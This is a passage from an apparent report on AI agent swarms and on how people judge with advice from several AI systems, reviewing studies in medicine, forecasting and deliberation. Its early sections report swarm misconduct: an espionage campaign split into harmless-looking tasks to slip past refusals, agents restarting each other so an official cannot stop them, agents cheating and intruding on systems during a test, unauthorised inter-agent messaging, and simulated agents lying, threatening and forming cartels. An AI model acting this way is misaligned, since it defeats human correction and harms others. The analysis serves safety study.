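In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that developers cannot make groups of agents safe by working on one model at a time, because aligned agents may not be aligned as a collective and real environments will always include some unaligned agents. They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the alignment of each agent.

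They illustrate the problem with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back and ten carry on. Only those ten have anything to sell, so more boats may ignore the next warning. The example is a good argument for rules and penalties that apply to every boat, but it does not show that well-behaved members can form a badly behaved group, because the ten boats behaved badly from the start.

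The driving experiment is better evidence for that claim. Each model followed a rule that is safe in its own country, but together they blocked emergency vehicles. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* adds a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers had used its model Claude for a spying campaign, which they divided into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents to carry out. An agent that refuses every request it recognises as harmful can still contribute to harm if it sees only one piece of the plan.

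A group of agents might not accept correction either, even if each member does. Anderson cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that shows this. Suppose every hedgerow agent stops when the official tells it to and, because programs sometimes crash, restarts any other agent that stops unexpectedly. Both rules are sensible, but when the official stops one agent, another restarts it, so the official can stop the swarm only by stopping all the agents at once.

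Anderson cites a study by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied how misaligned ideas spread from agent to agent, but found the risk easy to reduce at present. Anderson suggests this result may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the ideas that would spread in a real swarm.

The July incident is weaker support for the claim than it might seem, because many of the agents were not well behaved to begin with. Anderson notes that an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already exploring ways to cheat. The agents also lacked the usual safeguards. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls from its public version of ChatGPT could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems during the same test. The group would probably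 have behaved much better if its members had been better behaved individually.

But the group did make things worse. Agents shared discoveries that most would not have made alone, and some cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. According to Pavlova and Tanaka, a few agents wrongly concluded from a research paper that the test would disqualify answers found by the wrong method. That belief spread, and agents that already had the right answer spent days on an intrusion that could not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how answers were found.

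Bariach and Law are therefore right that good members do not guarantee a good group, but the quality of the members still matters. Better models reduced abandoned work in Anthropic's game-building groups and made truces far more common. A single agent that refuses to continue can also sometimes stop a group from doing harm.

Training agents to work well in groups involves a trade-off. OpenAI believes its agents' unauthorised communication resulted from training in which agents worked together on authorised tasks. It now plans to train them to distrust instructions from agents without authority over them. But agents that hold too firmly to their own instructions may sabotage one another, as in the fight over the Python software. Anderson reports that some of Anthropic's training to help Claude resist hostile agents, along with training for business tasks, led it to lie, threaten rivals and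 form cartels in a simulated business competition. These behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.

Testing each agent separately would reveal few of these problems. *The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that accidents can arise from interactions among controllers that all work as designed, so someone who can act on the results has to check the whole system. Anderson found only two examples of group testing in what AI developers publish with new models: some basic tests for Claude Opus 5 and the simulated business competition. A ministry that buys a swarm would therefore need its own tests. It could give two agents incompatible instructions and see whether they ask an official to decide, or give the decisive tenancy record to only one agent and see whether that record makes it into the final recommendation.

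## Do people judge better with advice from several AI agents?

Most experiments on people working with AI give each person one adviser. Their results provide a baseline for judging whether several advisers are better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported how well people did alone, the AI system did alone, and the two did together. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread.

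People with AI outscored people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but they scored 0.23 standard deviations below either the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. So AI usually improved human judgement without producing complementarity, and an organisation that cared only about the score would have done better to use the stronger one alone.

That average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI system was better, the combination fell 0.54 short of it. In one example, the AI system was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time alone and 90% with AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews 55% of the time alone and 69% with AI, so they would have done better to accept its answer every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task can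 also tell when to distrust the advice. If so, better models will make it harder for the combination to beat both, because people will be better than the AI system on fewer tasks.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone analysed 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They found the same pattern. People with AI outscored people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure is less certain, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI system alone. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so few can have tested the latest models.

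People and AI working together did better when they handled different parts of a task, although this is only a correlation. In the hedgerow case, agents might count the farms and estimate the costs while the official decides how much the birds are worth.

Some experiments do find that people and AI work better together. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone. The paper attributes the benefit to skills such as getting information from the model and checking it for errors, rather than to copying its answers. But people might have less to add to a model much stronger than GPT-4o.

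### Forecasting with AI help

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024) gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant they could consult. One assistant gave high-quality advice, and another was designed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical predictions. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by between 24% and 28% compared with the control group. Excluding one unusual question, the high-quality assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%.

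Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped a lot. People may have benefited from discussing the question with a capable model even when its forecasts were poor. The comparison does not show whether people did better than the assistant would have done alone.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compares people working with AI to people alone, models alone and a prediction market. On a scale where lower is better, people alone scored 14.7, four models alone scored between 4.6 and 7.1, and the market scored 3.5. The results for people with AI depended on how they worked. "Cyborgs", the study's term for people who interweave their own work with the model's, matched or beat the market, while "automators" and "validators" did not come close to it.

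Cyborgs stood out for intellectual humility, or willingness to accept that they might be wrong. General cognitive ability did not predict accuracy among people using AI. The people who worked as cyborgs differed from the others to begin with, so the study does not show that an official could do as well by copying their methods. But it offers little support for having ministry officials only validate a swarm's finished analysis.

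### Combining physicians' answers with models' answers

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence that people can add something to a group of models. The researchers used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform, where physicians had already submitted 40,762 ranked lists of possible diagnoses. They gave these cases to five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and asked each for its five most likely diagnoses.

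Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then received a score of 1 divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for whoever suggested it. Each model had its own weight, but all physicians shared one. The researchers set the weights using a fifth of the cases and tested the method on the rest.

Suppose a model has a weight of 0.6 and a physician 0.4. The model lists pneumonia first and tuberculosis second, while the physician lists tuberculosis first. Pneumonia scores 0.6 and tuberculosis scores 0.6 × ½ + 0.4 = 0.7, so tuberculosis comes first in the combined list even though the model has more weight.

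Groups that mixed physicians and AI models did better than physicians alone or models alone. Adding the best model to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician. Adding one physician to a model also improved the results for all five models, although four of them were better than the average physician.

This was possible because physicians and models made different mistakes. The most complete model listed the correct diagnosis in 66% of cases and an individual physician in 51%. But the physician listed it in about 30% of the cases the model missed, so at least one of them had it in about 76% of all cases. When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom put the same wrong diagnosis first, whereas two models did so more often. Votes for wrong diagnoses therefore tended to be spread over several answers, while votes for the correct one added up.

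These figures probably overstate what a hospital would gain. The platform's editors may have left out very common and very difficult cases, and the researchers call the improvement an upper bound. Physicians also added least to the best model, and today's models are much better than those in the study.

The physicians never saw the models' answers, so the formula made the group more accurate without improving any physician's judgement. A hospital that adopted the combined list as its diagnosis would treat the physician as one voter among several. If the hospital instead showed the list to a physician who then made the diagnosis, the result would depend on how well that physician used the advice.

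Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found that people use advice rather badly. They compared AI advice with a method in which a person and an AI system judge a case separately. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person judges the case without AI advice and breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this method using ten sets of existing decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to fake news. The method beat AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

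Their figures show where the gain came from. In 100 typical cases, the person and the AI system disagreed in about 34, with the AI system right in 21 and the person right in 13:

- People who received advice accepted the AI system's answer in only 34% of the 21 cases, and kept their own in 80% of the 13. They got about 17.5 of the 34 right.
- The second person sided with the AI system in 71% of the 21 cases and with the first person in 47% of the 13. This method got about 21 right.

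People with advice were therefore good at rejecting wrong answers mainly because they rejected most answers that contradicted their own. The tie-break method needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse than advice with explanations in three comparisons where people did barely better than chance. But it lets an organisation use human judgement without relying on people's ability to judge AI advice.

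### Microsoft's panel of AI doctors

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested an AI panel that worked without physicians. In their Microsoft system, MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles. One keeps a list of likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to wasteful tests, and one checks the panel's work for consistency. The panel debates and then agrees to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

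The researchers built an exercise from 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The panel started with a few sentences about a patient and had to request everything else, including test results, which another model supplied. The researchers also estimated the cost of the tests.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 model alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
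| The panel, running on o3, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| The panel, running on o3, with no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The panel and o3 alone were both about four times as accurate as the physicians, but the panel mainly reduced the cost. In one case, o3 alone ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel reached the right diagnosis for $795 after a question revealed that the patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. Across models, the panel improved accuracy by an average of 11 points, with larger gains for weaker models.

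The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage. All 21 were generalists, who would normally refer such cases to specialists, and the researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other outside sources. They saw only the 56 most recent cases. None of the patients was healthy, so the exercise could not measure how often the panel would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

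Even a perfectly fair comparison of the panel alone with physicians alone would test replacement more than augmentation. It would help a hospital choose between the two. To test augmentation, the researchers would need a group of physicians who used the panel, to see whether they did better than both the panel alone and physicians alone. They would also need a group of physicians who used o3 alone, to see whether advice from five roles helps a physician more than advice from one model.

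The panel's role that challenges the leading diagnosis could be very useful to a physician, but the panel settles its disagreements internally and produces one action. A physician who saw only that action would not know what the objections had been.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports both a benefit and a risk of giving physicians a model to work with.

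### Do several agreeing agents sway people more than one?

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 94 people discuss two social issues, one of them self-driving cars, with one, three or five agents. The agents all took the same side. The researchers kept the content the same and changed only the number of agents, so the larger groups offered no extra evidence.

When three agents disagreed with a participant, the participant moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale. With one agent, participants moved an average of 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents did not increase the shift, and some participants reacted against them. The effect of adding agents was clear on only one of the two issues, and the exact sizes of the shifts are uncertain because each group had about 30 people.

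Participants felt more pressure to agree with larger groups of agents, but did not rate those groups as more informative. When asked directly about pressure, 1 of 31 people reported it with one agent, 4 of 33 with three and 6 of 30 with five. One person compared the five agents to a school clique that had left them out.

In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), one agent tried to persuade a participant while a second agent listened. Participants changed their attitudes more when the second agent accepted the argument partway through than when it held out. Before the second agent gave in, participants were less persuaded than people who had no second agent. So a second agent can make people more or less resistant to persuasion, depending on what it does.

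These experiments concern opinions, where giving in to a group is not necessarily a mistake. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) used questions with right answers. In its main experiment, 260 people predicted 50 facts, such as whether someone's income was above $50,000. Each participant answered, read advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. Every adviser was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for participants before the advice. The advisers were simple statistical models with explanations written by GPT-4o, so they differed from one another in ways that agents running on the same language model might not.

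Three advisers helped more than one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, final accuracy rose from 70.6% with one adviser to 73.7% with three. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Participants who had the right answer about someone's income kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers gave the wrong one. Unanimous advice also made people more confident. This is worrying because models that share errors can be unanimously wrong far more often than independent ones, as Kohli's panel of judges showed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that advice can also discourage people from admitting uncertainty, even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

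A single AI agent can reinforce a person's mistake by agreeing with it, even when another agent disagrees. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran quiz tournaments in which teams of experienced players gave an answer, saw the answers of two AI agents and then made a final choice. When a team was wrong, one agent agreed with it and the other agent was right, the team failed to switch to the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Similarly, an official who already favours the hedgerow scheme may dismiss a better-informed critic if just one agent supports the scheme.

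### Does disagreement help people catch errors?

Participants in Tsuchiya and Baba's study were less likely to change their answers when the advisers disagreed with one another. This helped participants who had correctly judged someone's income. They kept their answer 60% of the time when two of three advisers wrongly contradicted them, compared with 21% when all three did. But it also made participants who were wrong less likely to correct themselves. They switched to the right answer 46% of the time when two advisers were right, compared with 90% when all three were.

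Caution therefore raised accuracy by 39 percentage points when the majority was wrong and lowered it by 44 when the majority was right. By these figures, caution would improve accuracy overall only if the majority was wrong in more than about 53% of the cases where it contradicted the participant. With five advisers, a three-to-two split lowered people's confidence without improving their accuracy.

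Showing people the parts of a recommendation does not necessarily help either. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) broke AI advice down by the type of data behind it. How the advice was presented changed how often people followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When people overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one.

Large panels also disagree often, even when they work well. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers would split, with at least two on each side. If 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but the panel still splits 61% of the time. An official who investigated every split would usually find that the majority was right.

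A close vote contains useful information. If independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.7/0.3, and each vote against it divides them by the same amount, so only the margin matters. An eight-to-six vote gives odds of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, so the majority has an 84% chance of being right. Two advisers who agreed would give the same odds, so the official should give both results about the same weight.

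Disagreement between AI agents seems more useful when people can examine the arguments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after two AI systems had debated them than after hearing from a single AI consultant. When the consultant argued against a person's initial belief, average accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) also reports that debate helps people correct themselves.

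In a debate about whether a claim is true, one side always defends the right answer, but the agents in a swarm may all miss it, for example by overlooking the tenant farmers.

The quiz tournaments suggest that agents help people more by citing evidence than by stating their confidence. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an agent's explanation cited specific clues in the question. When people and agents disagreed, choosing the more confident side worked little better than chance. An official would probably learn more from an agent that attached the tenancy records than from one that said it was 93% sure.

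### How these arrangements do on the four tests

Participants in the advice experiments made the final decisions. But when all three of Tsuchiya and Baba's advisers agreed about someone's income, participants gave the same answer 97% of the time, so removing the participants would have changed almost none of those decisions. When the advisers split, participants agreed with the majority 73% of the time, so they had more influence on the result.

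Gor and colleagues' quiz teams are the clearest case of people with several agents beating both people alone and AI alone. In 5.5% of cases, the teams found the right answer when neither the players nor the agents had it at first. However, the organisers wrote the questions so that people's strengths would make up for the agents' weaknesses and vice versa, which most ministries cannot arrange.

Tsuchiya and Baba's result is harder to interpret. People with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time on the income task, more often than any one adviser. But a majority vote of three independent advisers, each right 70% of the time, would be right 78% of the time. These advisers were not fully independent, so their vote may have been less accurate than that. Studies should still test whether people using a panel of agents do better than the panel's own majority vote, as well as better than people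 with one agent.

The evidence is weakest on people's ability to notice errors. They often reject wrong advice, but they also reject much of the right advice, and they are least likely to object when all the agents make the same mistake. The quiz teams' error rate did fall with practice, from 28% to 18% over the rounds. They learned what their agents were good at by seeing them succeed and fail, but a hedgerow official would have to wait years for that kind of feedback.

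None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people would keep their skills. Vaccaro and colleagues say the same of the studies in their newer analysis. Asking people to answer before they see advice, as the quiz and the tie-break method do, at least gives them regular practice. It also gives the ministry a record of what its officials would have decided without the swarm.

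## Can AI agents help a group of people reach a better judgement?

Designers can have many people make the judgement and use software or AI agents to connect them, instead of surrounding one person with several agents. The members of such a swarm are people, so there is a good case that humans still make the judgement. But the software still has influence, because it may determine how much each person's view counts or which arguments each person hears.

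### Pulling on the same puck

Unanimous AI, a company that Louis Rosenberg founded in 2014, sells a method called Artificial Swarm Intelligence. Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis*, describe how radiologists used it to estimate the probability that a patient had pneumonia:

1. Each radiologist looks at the same chest X-ray. A separate screen shows a puck surrounded by five ranges of probability, from 0–5% to 85–100%.
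2. All the radiologists pull on the puck at the same time, using a mouse to move a magnet. They are anonymous and cannot talk to each other.
3. An algorithm decides from moment to moment how much each pull counts. It estimates each person's conviction by comparing the way their magnet moves with the way the others' do.
4. Everyone sees where the puck is heading and can hold firm, pull harder or switch sides. They usually bring it to one of the ranges within a minute.
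5. A formula turns the record of all this pulling into a single probability.

The formula averages the midpoints of the ranges, weighting each by the square of the total pull towards its range. If the group pulled towards 5–25% with a force of 3 and towards 0–5% with a force of 2, the weights would be 9/13 and 4/13. The midpoints are 15% and 2.5%, so the estimate would be about 11%.

Unlike a vote, this lets people show how strongly they hold a view and change their minds. But they lose some of the independence that makes a crowd accurate, because everyone watches the same puck. They also can't give reasons, so a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow that the others missed can only pull harder. And strong conviction doesn't always mean someone is right, as the quiz teams found when they compared confidence levels.

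### What happened with the X-rays

Patel and colleagues tested the method with 13 radiologists from Stanford and Duke universities, in groups of seven and six. Each group judged 50 X-rays, 20 of them from patients with pneumonia. The researchers also tested CheXMax, an AI model trained to read chest X-rays.

| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Average radiologist | 76% |
| Majority vote of the radiologists | 80% |
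| Radiologists using the puck | 84% |
| CheXMax alone | 82% |
| CheXMax, with the puck groups judging doubtful cases | 91% |

The puck's advantage over a vote was two or three X-rays in each group. The radiologists also judged each X-ray alone before judging it together, so just looking twice may have helped them.

The combination with CheXMax is more impressive. The model classified 30 of the X-rays, and the 20 with its least confident predictions went to the two groups. The groups gave 40 verdicts on these and overruled the model 11 times, correctly in 10 cases. The groups and the model made different kinds of mistakes. The groups missed 30% of pneumonia cases but rarely diagnosed pneumonia in patients without it. CheXMax missed only 10% but raised more than three times as many false alarms.

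This is complementarity, though the test was very small. The researchers used the same X-rays to choose which cases counted as doubtful and to measure accuracy, but accuracy stayed between 88% and 92% when they sent anywhere from 16% to 32% of the cases to the radiologists. A simple vote among the radiologists might have got many of the same cases right. No radiologist judged the other 60% of the X-rays, so the arrangement augmented human judgement on the doubtful cases and replaced it on the rest.

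Rosenberg and some of the other researchers worked for Unanimous AI. The closest thing to an independent check is *Utilizing a Digital Swarm Intelligence Platform to Improve Consensus Among Radiologists* (2022), by Shah, Nunes and colleagues, who all worked at the University of California, San Francisco. They used the company's platform to look for damaged cartilage in 36 knee scans, and measured agreement with surgeons' findings on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three radiologists scored 0.11 by majority vote and 0.34 with the puck, and five trainees scored 0.07 and 0.37.

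Most of the improvement came from recognising healthy knees. The radiologists correctly identified 2 of the 15 undamaged knees by vote and 8 with the puck, but with the puck they missed about 2 of the 21 damaged knees, where by vote they had missed none. Shah and colleagues left 15 days between the individual and group readings, which makes memory less of a problem, but the group reading still came second. They also say their sample was too small to establish a statistically significant difference. The result is therefore in the same direction as the Stanford experiment's but does not confirm it.

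Metcalf, Askay and Rosenberg presented business uses of the method in the *California Management Review* in 2019. The company's founder co-wrote the article, so those cases are not independent evidence either.

### Agents that carry arguments between groups

The puck works only when somebody has already listed the possible answers. For open-ended questions, Unanimous AI developed conversational swarm intelligence, in which people talk in small groups and AI agents carry points from one group to another. Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues explain in *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI* that conversation works best among four to seven people. In a much larger group, each person waits longer to speak, and the discussion turns into a series of monologues.

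Suppose the farming ministry invites 75 people to discuss the hedgerow scheme and divides them into 15 groups of five. In one group, a tenant farmer says she would need her landlord's consent to plant anything. An agent following the conversation summarizes her point and passes it to the agent in another group, which raises it there. If that group finds the point persuasive, it is more likely to spread to more groups.

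A "matchmaker" program decides where each point goes. It tracks which groups have produced something new and which have not received anything for a while, then picks the point most likely to challenge the receiving group, given what its members have said so far. This could counteract groups' tendency to repeat what everyone already knows. A senior official who talks a lot also has less influence, because they speak directly to only four other people.

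In 2025, Rosenberg and colleagues tested the method on two groups of about 75 people. The participants imagined working for a company with too many traffic cones or toilet plungers and had 12 minutes to think of new uses for them. Each group did one task in a single large chat room and the other in small linked groups, in opposite orders. Of the 147 people who completed a survey afterwards, 75% preferred the linked groups overall, and more than 80% felt more heard in them.

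The researchers did not measure whether the linked groups produced better ideas. Participants said these groups brought out better answers, but people can enjoy a discussion without reaching a better conclusion. The comparison was also with a chat room where 75 people typed at once, a format that is easy to improve on. A fairer comparison would have been the same 15 small groups without agents, followed by a vote on their best ideas.

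Other studies by the company do measure performance. In *Towards Collective Superintelligence* (2024), groups of about 35 people took an IQ test together. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the average individual scored 100, 35 people's separate answers combined scored 115, and the linked groups scored 128. So more than half of the gain came from pooling answers, which needs no agents. In *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024) had groups of 25 to 30 people pick players for a fantasy football contest over 11 weeks. The groups did better than 66% of people who answered a survey alone. That is a modest result, because a simple average of many people's judgements often beats the typical individual too.

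Agents can also bring new information to a group. In *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026) put an agent into groups of four or five baseball fans who were forecasting games. The agent followed the discussion, noticed when a fact was missing, searched the web and posted what it found. Groups picked the winner 76.4% of the time with the agent and 60.0% without it. The agent made no significant difference to forecasts of total runs, which the fans were much worse at predicting. The agents wrote only 18% of the messages in their groups.

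Three of the four researchers work for Unanimous AI, and the study covered only 34 games. It also doesn't show where the improvement came from. The agent might have forecast the winners just as well alone, or the fans might have done so if they had spent the time searching for themselves. People still make the forecast, but an agent that gives no opinion can affect it. In one discussion, the fans doubted San Francisco's pitching, and the agent posted facts in the pitcher's favour. The group still predicted a Boston win but by a smaller margin, which turned out to be right. If the agent had searched for facts about Boston instead, the forecast might have moved the other way.

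### The Habermas Machine

Accuracy is a poor measure when people disagree about what they want. For such cases, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, built a system that drafts statements a divided group can endorse. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) describes the system, which they named the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

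About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank them. The system then runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings. The participants rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner, which the system uses to produce revised statements for a final vote. The participants never talk to one another, and each question takes about 15 minutes.

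Suppose five people are discussing the hedgerow scheme. Draft A would pay every farmer, draft B would start with a trial in three counties, and draft C would pay nobody. The model predicts that two people would rank them A, B, C, one would rank them B, A, C, and two would rank them C, B, A. If only first choices counted, A and C would tie. But three of the five prefer B to A, and three prefer B to C, so B wins because it beats each alternative head to head.

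The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. In one, a randomly chosen member of each group received training, acted as mediator, and earned a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. Outside raters judged the system's statements clearer and more informative, but did not find them significantly fairer as summaries. Professional mediators might have done better than these amateurs.

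Groups were also less divided afterwards. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the percentages of people on each side, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. One person changing sides in a group of five usually moves the score by 40 points, so the average change was equivalent to about one person switching in every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge, so exposure to other views was not enough. But groups converged about as much when the human mediator had written the preferred statement, which suggests that the procedure matters more than the AI.

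A system that seeks agreement might simply side with the majority. Minorities made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Minorities therefore ended up with more influence on the wording than their share of participants, although opinions still moved towards the majority's side more often than the minority's.

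The team then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. On five of nine questions, there was some evidence that separate groups moved in the same direction. For instance, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. This could mean that people were persuaded by the better arguments, or that the model all the groups used had nudged them the same way. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side a group's statements favoured and the direction in which its members moved. That is reassuring, but the test would not detect subtler influences, such as the model presenting some arguments more vividly than others.

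### Is agreement the right goal?

Some critics object to the goal itself. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around consensus, and that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work things out for themselves. It also cites Palomo Hernández, who argues that the choice of training data and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a blog post for the computing magazine CACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

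Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly, without all holding the same view. This answers part of the objection, since a minister would find a fair account of why farmers disagree very useful. But the system rewards drafts that people are likely to endorse, and a vague draft can be easier to endorse than one that spells out a conflict.

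The system also does not check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the system assumes participants are already informed. If all five people wrongly believed that the scheme would cost £12 million in total, the group statement could repeat the mistake, and everyone might endorse it. An ordinary citizens' assembly reduces this risk by hearing from experts first, a step the virtual assembly did not include.

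Checking the output becomes much harder as groups grow. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that it is already difficult to tell whether a statement drawn from 1,000 people's opinions includes opinions nobody expressed. They suggest dividing the 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, combining the tables' statements in clusters of ten, and then combining the ten resulting statements into one. Participants could inspect the statements at each level.

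This would make errors easier to trace, but it could also lose minority views early. If 100 of the 1,000 people were tenant farmers, one at each table, every table's statement could omit the problem of landlords' consent. The later rounds would then have no record of a concern that a tenth of the participants shared. The organisers could reduce this risk by also seating some tenant farmers together.

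### How agents can steer a group

Other researchers at Google DeepMind later ran trials of agents that take part in a live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) gave 879 people, in groups of three, five minutes to discuss how to divide real donations among charities. Groups that agreed more had more say over where $7,200 went.

The AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but participants preferred having them, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive. Participation stayed as unequal as before by the researchers' measures. The facilitators also moved some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. A 5.5-point shift in a £50 million hedgerow budget would redirect £2.75 million. Participants trusted the process more in the conditions where the facilitators were influencing the result.

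This finding shows that participants' satisfaction is weak evidence that a process is fair, which matters for the brainstorming study, where the researchers measured only satisfaction. It does not refute the Habermas Machine results, because the facilitators here were general-purpose models with written instructions, while the Habermas Machine's models were specially trained for the task and worked from private written opinions.

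Agents can also help a discussion by introducing arguments that nobody has raised. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), a bot did this in ten-minute discussions about AI in healthcare. In two experiments with about 4,400 people in total, it broadened the range of arguments, even when participants knew it was an AI system. So organisers do not have to disguise an agent as a participant to get this benefit.

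Whoever runs such a system should keep a record of what each agent passed on and what it left out. Rosenberg and colleagues say their platform stores every assertion and can report how the group reached its decision. The ministry could use such a record to check whether the tenant farmer's point ever reached another group. The puck's movements would be harder to check, because the algorithm behind them is proprietary and gives some people's pulls more weight than others'.

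### When people could take the place of an AI swarm

These methods take a lot of people's time. The seven radiologists in one of the Stanford groups spent two hours on 50 X-rays, or about 17 minutes of expert time per X-ray, while a radiologist working alone took less than a minute. A 12-minute discussion among 75 people takes 15 hours of their time. An official who receives two analyses a day could not arrange such a discussion for each one, and it would be impractical to assemble 75 people to search software for bugs.

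*Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the limit on systems like the Habermas Machine, since participants still have to read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes that people delegate the deliberation to AI representatives. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) relies even less on people, having 368 AI personas deliberate in groups about policies, including rules for AI swarms. The personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, compared with 69% for another group's policy. This suggests that the deliberation responded to the personas' requests, but because personas also did the rating, it is not evidence that real people would be satisfied.

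There is already some reason to doubt that agents can stand in for particular people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) built agents to represent the participants in real discussions of a logic puzzle. The agent groups improved their answers in 61% of cases with one DeepSeek model and 85% with another, compared with 41% for the human groups. The agents also overstated how much the people had agreed. The ministry should have used the agents if it only wanted the puzzle solved, but they would have misled it if it wanted to know what those people would conclude after talking to each other.

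For the hedgerow scheme, likewise, agents are better suited to comparing hundreds of earlier schemes or rechecking the cost estimate every time the draft changes. It is better to have a group of people decide how to weigh birds against food production, or whether small farms deserve higher payments, because the answer depends on what people value and those people may have to live with the result. There are also few enough of these decisions that the ministry could afford to bring people together for them.

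People may also accept the result more readily, though they may not welcome AI in the process. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) contrasts the Habermas Machine's favourable ratings with less positive survey responses from 1,850 people in Germany, who were asked how useful AI would be for various deliberation tasks. They were judging the idea rather than actual AI output, but their views still matter because a ministry has to persuade people to take part before they can see any.

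A group of people can also know things that nobody has written down. An AI swarm could learn about the landlords' consent only from a document or by asking someone, while a tenant farmer in the discussion could mention it unprompted. The ministry would still have to invite tenant farmers, and at a time when they are not working.

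## What was left for people to decide when agent teams did research?

Research companies have tried the opposite arrangement, with up to 10,000 agents and only a few people. Their results in mathematics are correct, so these projects are good cases for seeing whether people or agents chose the problem, directed the work, checked it and understood the result.

### A prompt for 64 agents

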